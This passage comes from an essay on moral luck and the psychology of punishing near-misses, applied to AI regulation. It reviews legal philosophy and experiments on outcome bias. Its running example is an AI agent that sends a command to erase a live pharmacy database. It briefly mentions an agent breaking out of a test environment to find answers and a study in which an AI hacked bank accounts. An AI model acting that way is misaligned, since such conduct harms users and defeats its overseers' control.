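The crudest argument on the other side is that there can be no crime without harm, because the purpose of criminal law is to prevent harm. Feinberg finds this argument in a respected textbook by the legal scholars LaFave and Scott, and he thinks it is a plain mistake. A law meant to prevent harm has reason to forbid the kinds of conduct that tend to cause it, including attempts that happen to fail. The argument is even worse as advice to a regulator, because a regulator who waits for a harm to occur has failed to prevent it.

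Michael Moore, a legal philosopher, makes a much better case for punishing failed attempts less. People who want equal punishment often say that nobody should answer for what is outside their control, and that a shooter does not control whether the bullet hits. In Lamond's account, Moore replies that this confuses having no control with lacking total control. The gun might jam or the victim might move, but if the victim dies, it is because the shooter fired, and he could have chosen not to. That is enough control to hold him responsible for the death as well as the attempt. Those who think results matter add that killing is a worse wrong than trying to kill, because the victim is dead, and that someone who commits a worse wrong deserves more blame.

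Andrew Simester, whose book on criminal law Lamond is discussing, agrees that the killer is responsible for the death. He thinks the killer should be convicted of murder and not merely of an attempt, because accurate labels matter to defendants, victims and the public. But in Simester's view, the degree of blame depends on how badly a person responded to the reasons against acting, and that is settled when the person acts. Although the killer is also to blame for a death, he is no more blameworthy than the man who missed, so the two deserve the same punishment, other things being equal.

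Lamond is not convinced, particularly about recklessness. He argues that taking a deadly risk is wrong because somebody might die, and the person taking it knows this. By going ahead, he accepts that he will be guilty of something worse if somebody does die, much as a gambler accepts the result of a roll of the dice. If Simester is right, the person could console himself beforehand that a death would not make him any more to blame, which Lamond finds an odd thing to think.

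Lamond's argument has two limits that matter for AI. First, it applies to people who knew about the risk, so it might fit executives who ignored a warning about the filter, but not a company that never thought about restarts. Second, it doesn't excuse people whose risk-taking happened to cause no harm. Lamond assumes that someone who knowingly takes an unjustified risk is to blame, and asks only whether a death adds to the blame. Even if it does, the first company is no less at fault than it was when the command went out.

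Neither Moore's argument nor Lamond's gives a regulator much reason to prefer a weaker response to a near-miss when the aim is prevention. A death can make one company's conduct morally worse than another's, but it doesn't make the other company's next mistake any less dangerous. The arguments matter more when an agency imposes a fine to express blame, or when a prosecutor charges an executive after someone has died.

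Simester's position is easier to adapt. Using the OECD's terms, an agency could record the first night as a hazard and the second as an incident, but impose the same penalty for both. Victims would have an honest record of what happened to them, and the fine would not depend on luck.

### A lottery on the penalty

The philosopher David Lewis, in *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance*, looks for a way to defend lighter punishment for failed attempts without claiming that the lucky deserve less. He starts by imagining an open lottery. A court finds that someone tried to kill and exposed his victim to an 80 percent risk of death. It makes him draw from eight short straws and two long ones, and executes him if he draws a short one. Anyone who imposed the same risk faces the same odds, so in one sense the court treats them all equally.

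Lewis then changes the procedure one step at a time. An official could draw the straws before the trial. Winners could serve a short prison sentence, so that people still take the trial seriously even when they know the result of the draw. Instead of drawing straws, the official could re-enact the crime exactly, with the criminal losing if the stand-in victim died. Finally, the court could use the original crime as the draw. The criminal would be executed if the victim died and serve the short sentence if the victim lived. Lewis argues that none of these steps makes the procedure less just than the one before, and that courts in places with the death penalty already follow the last version. So if an open lottery would be just, so is the existing practice. He guesses that neither is just, but admits he can't explain why.

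The lottery is arguably fair to the prescription companies, since both faced the same 1-in-100 chance of losing. But it has serious faults as a way to prevent harm. The winner can carry on as before, so the first company's agent might be back at work the next night. The loser may also be unable to pay. To match a guaranteed fine of $500,000, a fine that falls on one company in a hundred would have to be $50 million, and many companies would go bankrupt before paying that much. Worst of all, the outcome of the lottery depends on whether the harm occurs, and a regulator is supposed to prevent that harm. If an AI system could kill thousands of people, nobody should want to wait and see whether it does before deciding whom to punish.

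Lewis's defence of leniency also doesn't justify ignoring near-misses. In his version the winner still stands trial, hears the court condemn what he did, and serves a short sentence. By that standard the first company should face at least an investigation and a modest penalty.

Before discussing the lottery, Lewis considers a simpler argument for leniency, that punishment only has to make crime unprofitable. A failed attempt brings no gain, so on this view it needs no punishment. Lewis replies that such a policy would deter only the most calculating criminals, and that punishment has other purposes. The argument has a more basic flaw when applied to carelessness, because a company that cuts its safety budget saves money immediately and keeps the savings if nothing goes wrong.

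### Harm as evidence

One argument for responding more strongly to harm still applies when we turn from judges to regulators. Lewis observes that determined, well-planned attempts succeed more often than half-hearted ones, so success is some evidence that an attempt was dangerous. He still thinks it unjust to sentence people on that basis, because success is unreliable evidence and courts usually have better evidence. He points out that nobody would accept longer sentences for older criminals if they turned out to be more determined than younger ones. Simester uses harm in a related way to explain why reckless endangerment is generally not a crime. He thinks legislators have good reasons to limit how much conduct they criminalise, and that actual injury is a rough proxy for how serious the risk was.

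A regulator often has little besides the outcome to judge a company by. Suppose half of all companies are careful and have filters that fail once in a hundred times, while the other half are careless and have filters that fail once in ten. An agent sends a mistaken command that could delete a company's database, and the regulator learns only whether the database survived. If the database is gone, there is a 91 percent chance that the company is careless. If it survived, the chance is 48 percent, slightly below the original 50 percent. A regulator that can inspect only one company should choose one that lost its database over one that didn't.

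Once the inspectors have read the logs and know how often each filter fails, however, they learn nothing more from the loss about how careless either company was. The evidence argument therefore supports using harm to decide whom to investigate first, but not a lighter penalty for a company whose carelessness the inspectors have already measured. It is also a poor reason to drop a near-miss case, because nine out of ten careless companies in the example keep their data.

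Some of what authorities do after a disaster doesn't involve judging anyone's conduct. Patients need their medicine, pharmacies need their records back, and someone may owe them compensation. Authorities can justifiably help the second company's customers more than the first's, because the first company's customers lost nothing.

The remaining argument for punishing failed attempts less appeals to public opinion. Kadish concedes that the law sometimes has to defer to people's irrational beliefs to keep the acceptance it needs to govern. Lewis makes a similar point with a story about gods who are angered by the sight of innocent blood and calmed only by the sight of guilty blood. He says the story may sometimes be true of the public, in which case it could be prudent, though still not just, to punish killers more severely than people whose attempts fail. The point may apply even more to regulators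 than to judges, since an agency depends on elected politicians for its budget and powers. An agency that fined a company for an incident in which nobody was hurt as heavily as one that had caused a disaster could lose the support it needs to fine either. That risk depends on whether people actually object to equal punishment, and whether they would object when the offender is a careless company rather than a would-be murderer.

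## Do people punish failed attempts less, and why?

Lay people generally want courts to punish a failed attempt, but less severely than a completed crime. Robinson and Darley asked 27 students and 21 New Jersey residents who were eligible for jury service to sentence a man in 14 short cases. In one case, he shoots a prosecutor dead. In another, he fires at the prosecutor and misses, and guards arrest him before he can fire again. On average, participants gave the murder roughly a life sentence (10.10 on a scale where 10 meant life and 11 death) and the miss between fifteen and thirty years in prison (8.38, where 8 meant fifteen years and 9 thirty).

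Another pair of cases is closer to most AI near-misses because John means no harm. He shoots at a target, knowing that there might be people behind it. The average sentence was 7.15 on the scale (a little over seven years) when he killed someone and 5.28 (less than two years) when he didn't. That is a drop of about as many steps as for attempted murder. Participants still wanted to send John to prison when he killed no one, so they weren't willing to overlook the risk just because no one had died.

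Participants also punished an attempt that could never have worked. John's average sentence for shooting a lifelike dummy he mistook for the prosecutor was 7.94, only slightly less than for shooting at the real prosecutor and missing. They would probably also have convicted the hunter who shot at the straw deer. But they were punishing John's intent to kill, which a careless company lacks.

With only 48 participants, the averages are rough. But the lighter sentences can't be explained by people forgetting how badly things could have gone, because every participant sentenced both the lucky and the unlucky John. Robinson and Darley had also told them that different cases didn't need different sentences.

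In *Justice, Liability, and Blame*, Robinson and Darley (1995) had used the same scale for a story about a locksmith who decides to rob a coin dealer's safe. If he got away with the coins, participants gave him an average of 3.4 years. If police stopped him while he was opening the safe, they gave him 1.8 years. But if he had only gone back to the shop to check that the safe was still there, 73 percent wanted no punishment. If people think about near-misses in the same way, they will react much more strongly to a mistake caught by the last safeguard than to one caught earlier.

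Luck affected the sentence even after the theft was over. A thief who felt sorry for the dealer and put the coins back got less than three months on average. If the police caught an equally sorry thief before he could return them, he got 1.8 years.

The same book contains an experiment that varied the risk. A wife tries to kill her husband by poisoning his breakfast. In some versions the poison is deadly, and in others, unknown to her, it can cause only stomach cramps. The versions also vary how likely the husband is to eat it. When the poison was deadly, the average sentence was 8.24 if he was fairly unlikely to eat it, 8.95 if he was almost certain to, and 9.81 if he ate it and died. Participants had put the risk at about 40 percent in the least likely version and 93 percent in the most likely one, so more than doubling the chance of death added 0.7 of a step to the sentence, and the death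 itself added another 0.9.

They also considered what the poison could have done. When the husband was very likely to eat it but came to no harm, the average was 7.39 if the poison could only have given him cramps and 8.95 if it could have killed him. People can evidently adjust a penalty to the harm someone risked. But the wife meant to kill in every version, and Robinson and Darley left it to later research to run the same test with a careless offender.

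### Wrongness and punishment

People may give a lucky offender a lighter sentence without thinking that what the offender did was less wrong. In *Crime and punishment*, Cushman (2008) asked about wrongness and punishment separately. In one story, Jenny is welding a piece of metal that her partner is holding. The versions differ in whether Jenny wants to burn her partner's hand, whether she thinks the heat will burn it, and whether the burn happens or the partner lets go in time. In the paper's first three experiments, 1,120 people answered questions online about eight stories like this, each with eight versions.

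Jenny's beliefs accounted for 62 percent of the variation in how wrong people judged her behaviour to be, her desires for 21 percent, and whether anyone got hurt for only 3 percent. The figures were almost the same when people judged whether her behaviour was permissible. But when they judged how much punishment she deserved, whether anyone got hurt accounted for 20 percent, her beliefs for 38 percent and her desires for 30 percent.

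If this carries over to companies, a near-miss may be a better basis for a new rule than for a fine. The outcome hardly affected people's views about what is permissible, which is what a rule sets, but it mattered much more to how they would punish, and a fine is a punishment. A near-miss still has to be noticed before it can lead to a rule, and the comparison is only a guess because Cushman didn't ask anyone to write one.

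Cushman explains his results by proposing that people judge in two ways at once. They trace a harm to whoever caused it, and they consider the mental state of the person who acted. Their judgments of wrongness depend mostly on that mental state, while their judgments of punishment also depend on whether the person caused harm.

This theory oddly predicts that people will be more lenient towards someone who tries to hurt a victim and fails if the victim then suffers the same harm from an unrelated cause. People will look for the cause of the harm, find that it wasn't the person who tried, and may let that person off. If the victim had come to no harm, there would be no cause to look for, and people would concentrate on the bad intention.

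Cushman tested this with a story about a runner who sprinkles poppy seeds on a rival's salad, convinced they will kill him. The rival isn't allergic to poppy seeds. In one version, he eats the salad and is fine. In the other, he dies because the salad also happens to contain hazelnuts, to which he is fatally allergic. Two hundred people read each version, and the share who chose no prison time for the runner was 19.5 percent when the rival lived and 34.5 percent when he died. In a second sample, with a hundred people per version, the figures were 16 and 45 percent. Those who chose prison gave similar sentences in both versions.

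Something similar could happen after an AI near-miss. Suppose the filter saves the first prescription company's database, but a fire in the data centre destroys it an hour later. Investigators looking for the cause of the loss would find the fire and might clear the company without asking much about the agent. However, Cushman tested this with only one story, about a would-be killer, and said the test needed repeating with others. A careless company also has no malicious intention for people to overlook, so the effect could be smaller, or people could be even readier to let the company off.

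### Judging one case or two

In most experiments on luck, each participant reads about only one outcome. In *No luck for moral luck*, Kneer and Machery examined whether people would still treat the lucky and the unlucky differently if they could compare the two.

In the main story, a mother is running a bath for her two-year-old son when the phone rings in the next room. She tells him to stand by the tub, believes that he will, and leaves for five minutes. In one version the mother, Anna, returns to find her son drowned, and in the other the mother, Beth, returns to find her son standing where she left him. One group of 196 Americans read about either Anna or Beth, and a separate group of 95 read about both. Everyone rated how wrong and how permissible it was to leave the boy, how blameworthy the mother was for doing so, and how much punishment she deserved.

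Kneer and Machery report the differences as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Judgment | Effect of outcome when people read one case | Effect when people read both | Share who rated both mothers the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 0.44 | 0.16 | 89% |
| Blame | 0.39 | 0.24 | 87% |
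| Permissibility | 0.26 | 0.06 | 96% |
| Punishment | 0.79 | 0.47 | 64% |

The effects on permissibility were too small to distinguish from chance. An effect of 0.79 means that if we picked one person who had read about Anna and one who had read about Beth, the first would choose the harsher punishment about seven times in ten.

Reading both cases reduced the effect on wrongness by almost two thirds, and the effects on blame and punishment by about two fifths. A small minority accounted for the remaining effects on wrongness and blame, but more than a third of the participants still punished the two mothers differently. Kneer and Machery then asked another 89 people directly, and 87 percent agreed that Anna was just as blameworthy as Beth, but only 52 percent agreed that she deserved just as much punishment.

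They repeated the experiments with a toymaker who switches to a paint supplier that has had problems with lead, and doesn't test the paint. In the unlucky version, three children die of lead poisoning. The outcome's effect on punishment was 1.07 for people who read one version and about 0.6 for people who read both. Fifty-five percent of those who read both gave the two toymakers the same punishment.

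Someone who reads two stories that differ only in their endings can guess what the experiment is about and may give equal ratings to seem consistent, so the ratings may not show what people really think. Kneer and Machery partly answer this worry with surveys that ask in abstract terms whether luck should matter. In one survey, whose participants had read no stories beforehand, about three quarters agreed that two people who differ only in luck are equally blameworthy, while just over half agreed that they deserve equal punishment.

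### Does this dissolve the problem of moral luck?

Philosophers have treated moral luck as a puzzle because two common beliefs seem to conflict. One is that people are responsible only for what they can control. The other is that a drunk driver who kills a child is more to blame than one who gets home safely. Kneer and Machery conclude that there is hardly any puzzle, because very few people hold the second belief when they compare the two drivers.

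One could reply that the puzzle remains for punishment, since a large minority of people who read about both mothers still wanted to punish the unlucky one more. The philosopher Victor Kumar approaches moral luck through punishment for this reason. Kneer and Machery answer that punishment has purposes besides matching blame, such as deterrence, so it can reasonably depend on results. This answer is incomplete because, as Kadish argued, deterrence is a reason to punish risk-takers whether or not they cause harm. Someone who wants to punish Anna more than Beth therefore needs a different justification.

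The wording of the questions also matters. Kneer and Machery asked how blameworthy each mother was "for leaving her son alone", which both had done. A participant could think Anna was also to blame for a death and still give both mothers the same rating. Cushman had asked how much "blame" a person deserved, and the outcome accounted for 22 percent of the variation in his participants' answers. He suggested to Kneer and Machery that the difference between "blame" and "blameworthy" might explain why their results differed from his, and they mention unpublished findings that are consistent with this.

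A survey also can't settle whether results *should* matter. If Moore is right that killing deserves more blame than trying to kill, the 87 percent who rated the mothers equally blameworthy are mistaken. But the experiments do weaken one argument for his view, that everyone finds the difference obvious.

### Why the outcome changes people's judgments

The simplest explanation of the outcome effect is that people react to the harm itself. When a child dies, they want someone held responsible, and they don't feel this as strongly when a reckless act hurts nobody.

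The outcome may also change how people see the risk. Once people know that something happened, they tend to think it was more likely all along, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Kneer and Machery asked 566 people, each of whom had read about only one of the mothers, how likely an accident had been. The five minutes were the same in both stories, but the average estimate was 59 percent among those who knew that the boy had drowned and 47 percent among those who knew that he was fine.

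The outcome could also make people see the mother as more negligent, though no more reckless. People who read about Anna agreed more strongly than those who read about Beth that the mother *should have* known an accident was likely. They did not agree more strongly that she *had* known this or had expected an accident.

Kneer and Machery think that these explanations are linked. The death makes the accident seem more probable, so people judge that the mother should have seen it coming, and therefore that she was more negligent and more to blame. In the toymaker experiment, the statistics suggested that this chain could account for the whole effect of the outcome on blame and wrongness, but only part of its effect on punishment. People may therefore also be reacting directly to the harm when they decide on punishment.

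These statistics have a weakness, because participants judged how much punishment Anna, the mother, deserved before they answered the questions about probability and negligence. Some may have decided that she deserved prison and then described the risk as high to justify it. Measuring people's opinions about carelessness can't rule this out, so a better test is to vary how careless the person in the story was.

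*They Should Have Known Better* (Nobes and Martin, 2021) uses a story about a driver called Cynthia, whose younger brother asks her to drive through a big pile of leaves at the side of the road. She does, and in one version the car kills two children hiding in the leaves, while in the other it hits only sticks. When Martin and Cushman used this story in 2016, 94 percent of participants wanted to punish Cynthia if the children died, and 85 percent wanted no punishment if she hit sticks. But the story left out how carefully she was driving, and participants may have filled in that detail themselves.

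Nobes and Martin gave each of 343 people, many of them students, one version of the scenario. Some versions gave no information about Cynthia's care, while others described her as not negligent, negligent or reckless. These descriptions greatly affected how much people blamed her, but the outcome had very little effect. The children's deaths raised blame by less than one point on a scale from 0 to 10, and most of that increase occurred because people thought Cynthia had been more negligent when the children died.

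The pattern for punishment was very different:

- When Cynthia was negligent or reckless and hit only sticks, 4 of 84 people wanted to jail her for at least a few weeks.
- When she was not negligent and the children died, 14 of 41 did.
- When she was negligent or reckless and the children died, 71 of 89 did.

People were about seven times as likely to want prison for a careful driver who killed two children as for a careless driver who killed nobody. On average, the deaths raised punishment by 5.4 points out of 10. Perceived negligence explained only about 0.6 points of the increase, and 4.5 points were a direct effect of the deaths.

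When the children died, carelessness raised the share of participants who wanted prison from about a third to four fifths. Most of Nobes and Martin's participants punished severely only when someone was careless and harm also occurred. This is awkward for a regulator, because a company that was reckless but by luck caused no harm meets only one of the two conditions.

Cynthia is a closer match for a careless AI company than John with his gun or the runner with his poppy seeds because, like the company, she puts other people at risk without wanting to hurt them. But in her lucky version, the pile contained only sticks, so no child was ever in danger, just as the lucky toymaker's paint contained no lead. In the near-miss at the first prescription company, by contrast, the agent did send the command to erase a live database. If the story had said that two children climbed out of the leaves a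 second before the car arrived, more people might have wanted to punish Cynthia. The figure of 4 in 84 may therefore exaggerate how lenient people would be towards a visible near-miss.

### Reducing the effect

If hindsight bias causes part of the outcome effect, correcting people's view of the risk should reduce that effect. In *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, Kneer and Skoczeń tested several ways of correcting it in ten experiments with 2,043 participants.

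In one story, a strawberry farmer called Ms Russel houses her workers near a river that flooded two years ago. She has paid for flood protection before, but this year she decides there will be no flood and spends the money on new kitchens for the workers. Either the river stays low, or a sudden downpour floods the houses and kills a worker and his two children. In the other, John tests a recently repaired car by speeding through a crossing on a road that is usually deserted. Either no other car is there, or he hits one and injures its driver.

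Kneer and Skoczeń compared people who read about only one outcome with people who got some kind of help:

| What participants read or did | Effect on punishment, flood | Effect on punishment, crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Read about one outcome only | 1.18 | 1.45 |
| Read about both outcomes, side by side | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Estimated the risk before learning the outcome | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Read both possible endings, then learned which one happened | 0.44 | 0.91 |
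| Read an expert's estimate of the risk | 0.63 | 1.12 |

Every method reduced the effect on punishment, but none removed it. Asking people to estimate the risk beforehand did not reliably change the effect on blame or negligence when Kneer and Skoczeń combined the results from both stories. Reading both endings worked better, even though participants knew that only one had happened.

In the flood story, an expert witness told the court that there had been a 5 percent chance of a flood that year. After reading this, people gave similar ratings for probability and negligence whether or not the flood had happened, but they still wanted to punish Ms Russel more if it had. So misjudging the risk can't explain a substantial part of the effect on punishment. The most likely explanation for that part is the direct reaction to harm.

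The expert's estimate also reduced the effect on punishment by about half in the flood story, which suggests that misjudged risk caused some of it. The estimate didn't fully correct participants' judgments of the risk, since over half still rated the flood as likelier than 5 percent just after reading the expert's figure.

Kneer and Skoczeń regard the effect of outcomes on blame as a bias, because it shrinks when people can compare the outcomes. They don't say the same of the effect on punishment as a whole. In both stories, only about half of the people who saw the outcomes side by side gave equal punishments, so many people seem to believe on reflection that a worse result deserves a harsher penalty. But Kneer and Skoczeń suspect that people who see only one outcome give it too much weight when they punish, since the effect was about twice as large for them.

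The effect isn't always a mistake, because a regulator who knows only the outcomes can reasonably be more suspicious of the company that lost its data. Kneer and Machery accept that an outcome can be evidence of how likely it was, but they point out that legal negligence depends on the risk as it appeared beforehand. In the flood story, an expert had already stated the risk, so participants learned nothing more about it from the flood.

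In real cases, an expert who estimates the risk after an accident already knows the outcome and may be as prone to hindsight bias as anyone else. Kneer and Skoczeń want courts to choose experts more carefully because one expert's estimate can have such a strong influence. A figure the company recorded before the accident would avoid hindsight bias, but a company that wants to look careful has a reason to record a low one.

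### What this means for regulators

Regulators normally look at one event at a time, and the outcome had the largest effect on punishment when people judged events that way. Kneer and Machery argue that moral and legal judgments generally also concern a single event, since people can rarely compare what happened with what might have happened.

Suppose an agency investigates the second prescription company after pharmacies have turned patients away for four days. The officials know the filter was down when it was needed, so its 1-in-100 chance of being down may look like an obvious danger that any competent engineer would have noticed. They could easily conclude that the company was negligent, and they would also have a $50 million loss to consider. Officials investigating the first company would learn that the same filter had worked, so the 1-in-100 chance might look like a reasonable risk.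 The two companies could therefore get very different penalties even if none of the officials believed that luck should matter.

Outcomes may also sway officials, even though they have more training and time than people who fill in online surveys and can read the engineers' logs. Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde surveyed professional judges in France and found that the outcome of a case affected their view of the defendant's state of mind. Kneer and Skoczeń cite similar results for legal experts in Germany and list a study by Kevin Tobia as a possible exception. This research was about whether someone had acted intentionally or knowingly, not whether a company had been careless. Kneer and Skoczeń say that researchers still need to find out whether outcomes also distort experts' judgments of negligence and recklessness.

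An agency could copy the conditions that reduced the effect. Before setting a penalty for a near-miss, its officials could read the file on an event that involved the same danger but caused harm. If they had no such file, they could write out what would have happened if the last safeguard had failed. For an event that did cause harm, they could write out how it could have ended without any. This would take little effort and should help most with judging how careless a company was. It would help less with setting the size of the penalty, because many people want a harsher penalty for a worse result even after making the comparison.

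Public opinion may therefore be less of an obstacle to equal penalties than Kadish and Lewis feared, at least when people know about both cases. Fifty-two percent of Kneer and Machery's participants agreed that the two mothers deserved the same punishment, and 62 percent agreed about the two toymakers. An agency that fined both prescription companies the same amount would then face a divided public. However, the participants were mostly American volunteers judging individuals rather than companies, and they had just read two stories that differed only in luck. Outside an experiment, most people would hear only about the company that caused harm and would judge that case alone.

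## How people judge machines, companies and narrow escapes

The participants in those experiments judged a mother, a driver, a farmer and a man with a gun. After an AI near-miss, the public judges a program, the company that built it and the company that ran it. Luck might affect these judgments more or less than it did in the experiments. A government can also act on a danger without blaming anyone, so it matters too whether a narrow escape leaves people feeling safer or more worried.

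### Machines and their results

Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021), in *How Humans Judge Machines*, wrote dozens of short scenarios, each with two versions in which a human or a machine does the same thing. They randomly assigned 5,904 Americans to the human or the machine versions, so nobody compared the two directly.

One set of scenarios tests the effect of luck. A tsunami is heading for a town of 10,000 people, and either a politician or an algorithm is responsible for the town's safety. The politician or algorithm can save half the people for certain, or try to save everyone with a 50 percent chance of success. The expected number of survivors is 5,000 either way. In some versions the politician or algorithm takes the safe option. In others they gamble, and either everyone lives or many people die. Between 150 and 200 people read each version.

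When the gamble failed, people rated the algorithm's decision as more harmful and less moral than the politician's, and fewer said they would have done the same. When both took the safe option, the moral ratings barely differed. Hidalgo and colleagues suggest that people give a politician credit for trying to save everyone, but see an algorithm that fails as defective. The results were similar for a forest fire and a hurricane.

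If people judge machines by results, they will have little to hold against a machine that does no damage. But people rated the algorithm well below the politician even when the gamble succeeded and everyone lived. A lower rating in both cases doesn't show that luck matters more for machines. To show that, the algorithm's ratings would have to fall further than the politician's between the successful gamble and the failed one.

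Better evidence comes from a statistical model that Hidalgo and colleagues fitted to more than 27,000 answers. It predicts how wrong people thought an act was (*W*) from how harmful (*H*) and how intentional (*I*) they thought it was, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Leaving out the terms that don't depend on harm or intention, the formulas are:

- For machines, *W* = 0.345*H* − 0.168*I* + 0.303*HI*
- For humans, *W* = 0.182*H* − 0.163*I* + 0.513*HI*

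The last term measures how much more harm counts when it seems intended, and it is much larger for humans. Harm by itself counts almost twice as much for machines as for humans. Hidalgo and colleagues sum this up by saying that people judge "humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes".

The formulas give a rough estimate of how much people would discount a near-miss. Suppose an act looks mostly accidental, with an intention rating of 0.2, and good luck lowers its harm rating from 0.8 to 0.2. The wrongness rating then drops by 0.24 for a machine and 0.17 for a human, so the machine gets about 40 percent more leniency. If the act looks fully intentional, the rating drops by 0.39 for a machine and 0.42 for a human, so the human gets slightly more. An agent that mistakes a live database for an old copy fits the accidental case. One that breaks out of a test environment to find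 the answers may look more deliberate, which would shrink the gap between machine and human.

This estimate is fragile. Hidalgo and colleagues themselves call one of their assumptions "heroic", meaning hard to believe. The model treats perceived harm and intention as given, although both changed depending on whether people read about a human or a machine. It also draws on very different scenarios, from car accidents to biased hiring, and most of them don't have both a lucky and an unlucky version. Finally, people rated how harmful the action was, rather than the outcome. Someone who thinks that trying to erase a live database is very dangerous might give it a high harm rating even though a filter stopped it.

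Differences between judgments of humans and machines have also proved hard to reproduce. Earlier researchers found that people blamed a human for diverting a runaway trolley to kill one person instead of four, but blamed a robot for *not* diverting it. When Hidalgo and colleagues asked 200 people the same questions, they found only a slight difference, which could have been due to chance.

### Blaming the robot or the company

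Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, tested the effect of luck more directly, with a story in which only the weather determines whether anyone gets hurt. Jarvis manages a farm's potato fields and uses a new fertilizer that pollutes the groundwater. In a dry season, many people in the area suffer serious health problems, but in a rainy one, the rain dilutes the fertilizer and nobody falls ill. Jarvis is a human employee, a subcontractor called Jarvis Ltd., or a robot that can make its own decisions, and either knows about the pollution or doesn't. Each of 513 Americans read one of the twelve versions and rated how wrong Jarvis's action was and how much blame Jarvis deserved.

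What Jarvis knew had a large effect on blame. The weather had almost none on average, but that average combines opposite reactions. People blamed the company about as much as the human employee in every version. If the employee or company didn't know about the pollution, people blamed them more when someone fell ill, but if they did know, the outcome made no reliable difference. People blamed the robot less when someone fell ill than when nobody did.

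The result for companies is the most useful to a regulator, who can fine a company but not a robot. It suggests that people judge companies much as they judge individuals, at least when assigning blame. It also suggests that a company benefits most from good luck when it didn't know about the danger, so it would be natural for a developer to claim ignorance after a near-miss. An internal email warning about the filter would undermine that defence. What investigators learn about what the company knew could therefore affect public opinion as much as the lack of victims does.

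However, each version had only about 43 readers, too few to reliably detect a difference smaller than about 0.6 standard deviations. The experiment could have missed a moderate effect of the outcome on blame for a company that knew about the pollution. Stuart and Kneer also didn't ask about recklessness or about punishment, the judgment that outcomes affected most in the experiments on human offenders.

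They did ask what Jarvis knew and wanted. People attributed knowledge to the robot about as readily as to the human and the company. When Stuart and Kneer offered the more cautious statement that the robot "had information" about the pollution, people didn't prefer it. So the public may attribute a guilty mind to an AI system even where a court would not.

The evidence that people blame a robot less after harm is weak. The difference was barely statistically significant when the robot knew about the pollution, and not significant when it didn't. Stuart and Kneer suggest one possible explanation: after real harm, people want to find the human who is truly responsible, so they play down the robot's part. When nobody is hurt, they have less reason to look for a human, and they leave the blame with the robot. If this is right, people might describe an AI near-miss as the work of a rogue program,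 but describe the same event as a company's fault if it had victims. After a near-miss, the company would then face less anger, and a larger share of that anger would be directed at the program, which no court can punish.

A more recent experiment doesn't fit that explanation well. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 people read about a user who told an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts, causing real losses. They gave the AI an average blame rating of 78 and the user 45, although the user was a human they could have held responsible. But the user had asked for something innocent, and participants weren't asked to rate a developer.

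In three of Hidalgo and colleagues' scenarios, a company publishes an advertisement that shocks the public. People held the company more responsible, relative to the advertisement's designer, when the designer was an AI system than when it was a human marketer. Hidalgo and colleagues point out that managers often delegate work partly to pass on the blame if it goes wrong, and that using AI removes this protection. Those advertisements had already caused outrage, though, so the result doesn't show whether people would hold the company responsible, rather than just the AI, after an event that hurt nobody.

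Juries can't make an AI system pay damages, so they have to consider who else is at fault. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) compares how mock jurors divide fault when they can assign some to the AI and when they can't. The earlier research it reviews is inconsistent. In one experiment, people blamed a human, a group and an AI-driven robot about equally. In another, based on publicised AI failures, people thought worse of what the AI had done but no worse of the organisation, programmers or users behind it. Two studies of self-driving cars reached different conclusions about whether people blame the automated driver more or less.

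It is too early to say that people make light of a harmless AI failure more than a harmless human one. Somewhat better evidence suggests that they blame a careless company much as they would blame a careless person. If so, when no harm results, they would reduce their blame for the company at least as much as they would for a person.

### Near-misses that pass for successes

Most of the experiments on near-misses suggest that they reassure people rather than frighten them into wanting new rules. If near-misses did frighten people in this way, the reduced blame they attract might not matter much.

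In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a failure, or a near-miss that only chance kept from failing. Participants rated the manager about the same after a near-miss as after a success, and differently after a failure. In the experiments on careless mothers and drivers, participants had judged the lucky ones less harshly, but many still disapproved of what they had done. Dillon and Tinsley's participants, by contrast, hardly seemed to count the near-miss against the manager.

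Worryingly, NASA staff made this mistake too. Working for an organisation that takes large risks is apparently not enough to teach people to treat near-misses as warnings. Expertise in risk may not be enough either. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011), near-misses with floods and hurricanes made both professional risk experts and members of the public less likely to protect themselves from the next flood or hurricane.

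Dillon and Tinsley then examined how near-misses affect later decisions. In one experiment, all participants saw the same data on past failures, but only some also got a paragraph about near-misses. Across this second set of studies, people with near-miss information were more likely to choose the riskier option. They felt the risk was lower, although they didn't necessarily think failure was less probable.

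Dillon and Tinsley's participants, unlike the official who learned from a run of harmless AI breakouts, seem to have become less worried without changing their estimate of the odds. Telling them the correct odds may therefore not make them more careful.

People outside the laboratory don't always relax after a narrow escape. In 1996, many people in South Carolina evacuated before Hurricane Bertha, which missed the state, and Hurricane Fran threatened it soon afterwards. Research by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter, cited in Dillon's *Close encounters*, found that the unnecessary evacuation had only a minor influence on what people decided the second time. The Social Policy Institute at Washington University in St. Louis found that households a tornado had narrowly missed changed their financial behaviour afterwards, and that those with more unused credit on their bank cards reacted more strongly.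 Nearby damage reminded these households of what they had escaped, but people seldom have such a reminder after an AI near-miss.

Such reminders are central to Dillon and her colleagues' explanation. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, attribute the false sense of safety to people seeing a near miss as a disaster that did not occur rather than one that almost happened. Dillon reports that people are more likely to prepare for the next hazard when the information they get stresses how an event almost caused harm than when it suggests that everything held up.

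They may still prepare no more than people who have heard of no near-miss. In Dillon's account, information about the harm counteracts the reassuring effect of the escape, but it could do so by only returning people to where they started. If AI near-misses work the same way, a frank description might leave public support for regulation roughly where it was, while a soothing one would reduce it. For a scare to be enough, the frank description would have to raise support above its earlier level.

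### The same night, described twice

The morning after its near-miss, the first prescription company could issue this statement: "Last night our safeguards blocked an incorrect maintenance command. Every pharmacy had normal service, and our filter worked exactly as designed."

A critic could write instead: "Last night an AI agent tried to erase the live records that pharmacies need to fill prescriptions. A single filter stopped it. At another company, the same command went out while the same filter was down, and pharmacies turned patients away for four days."

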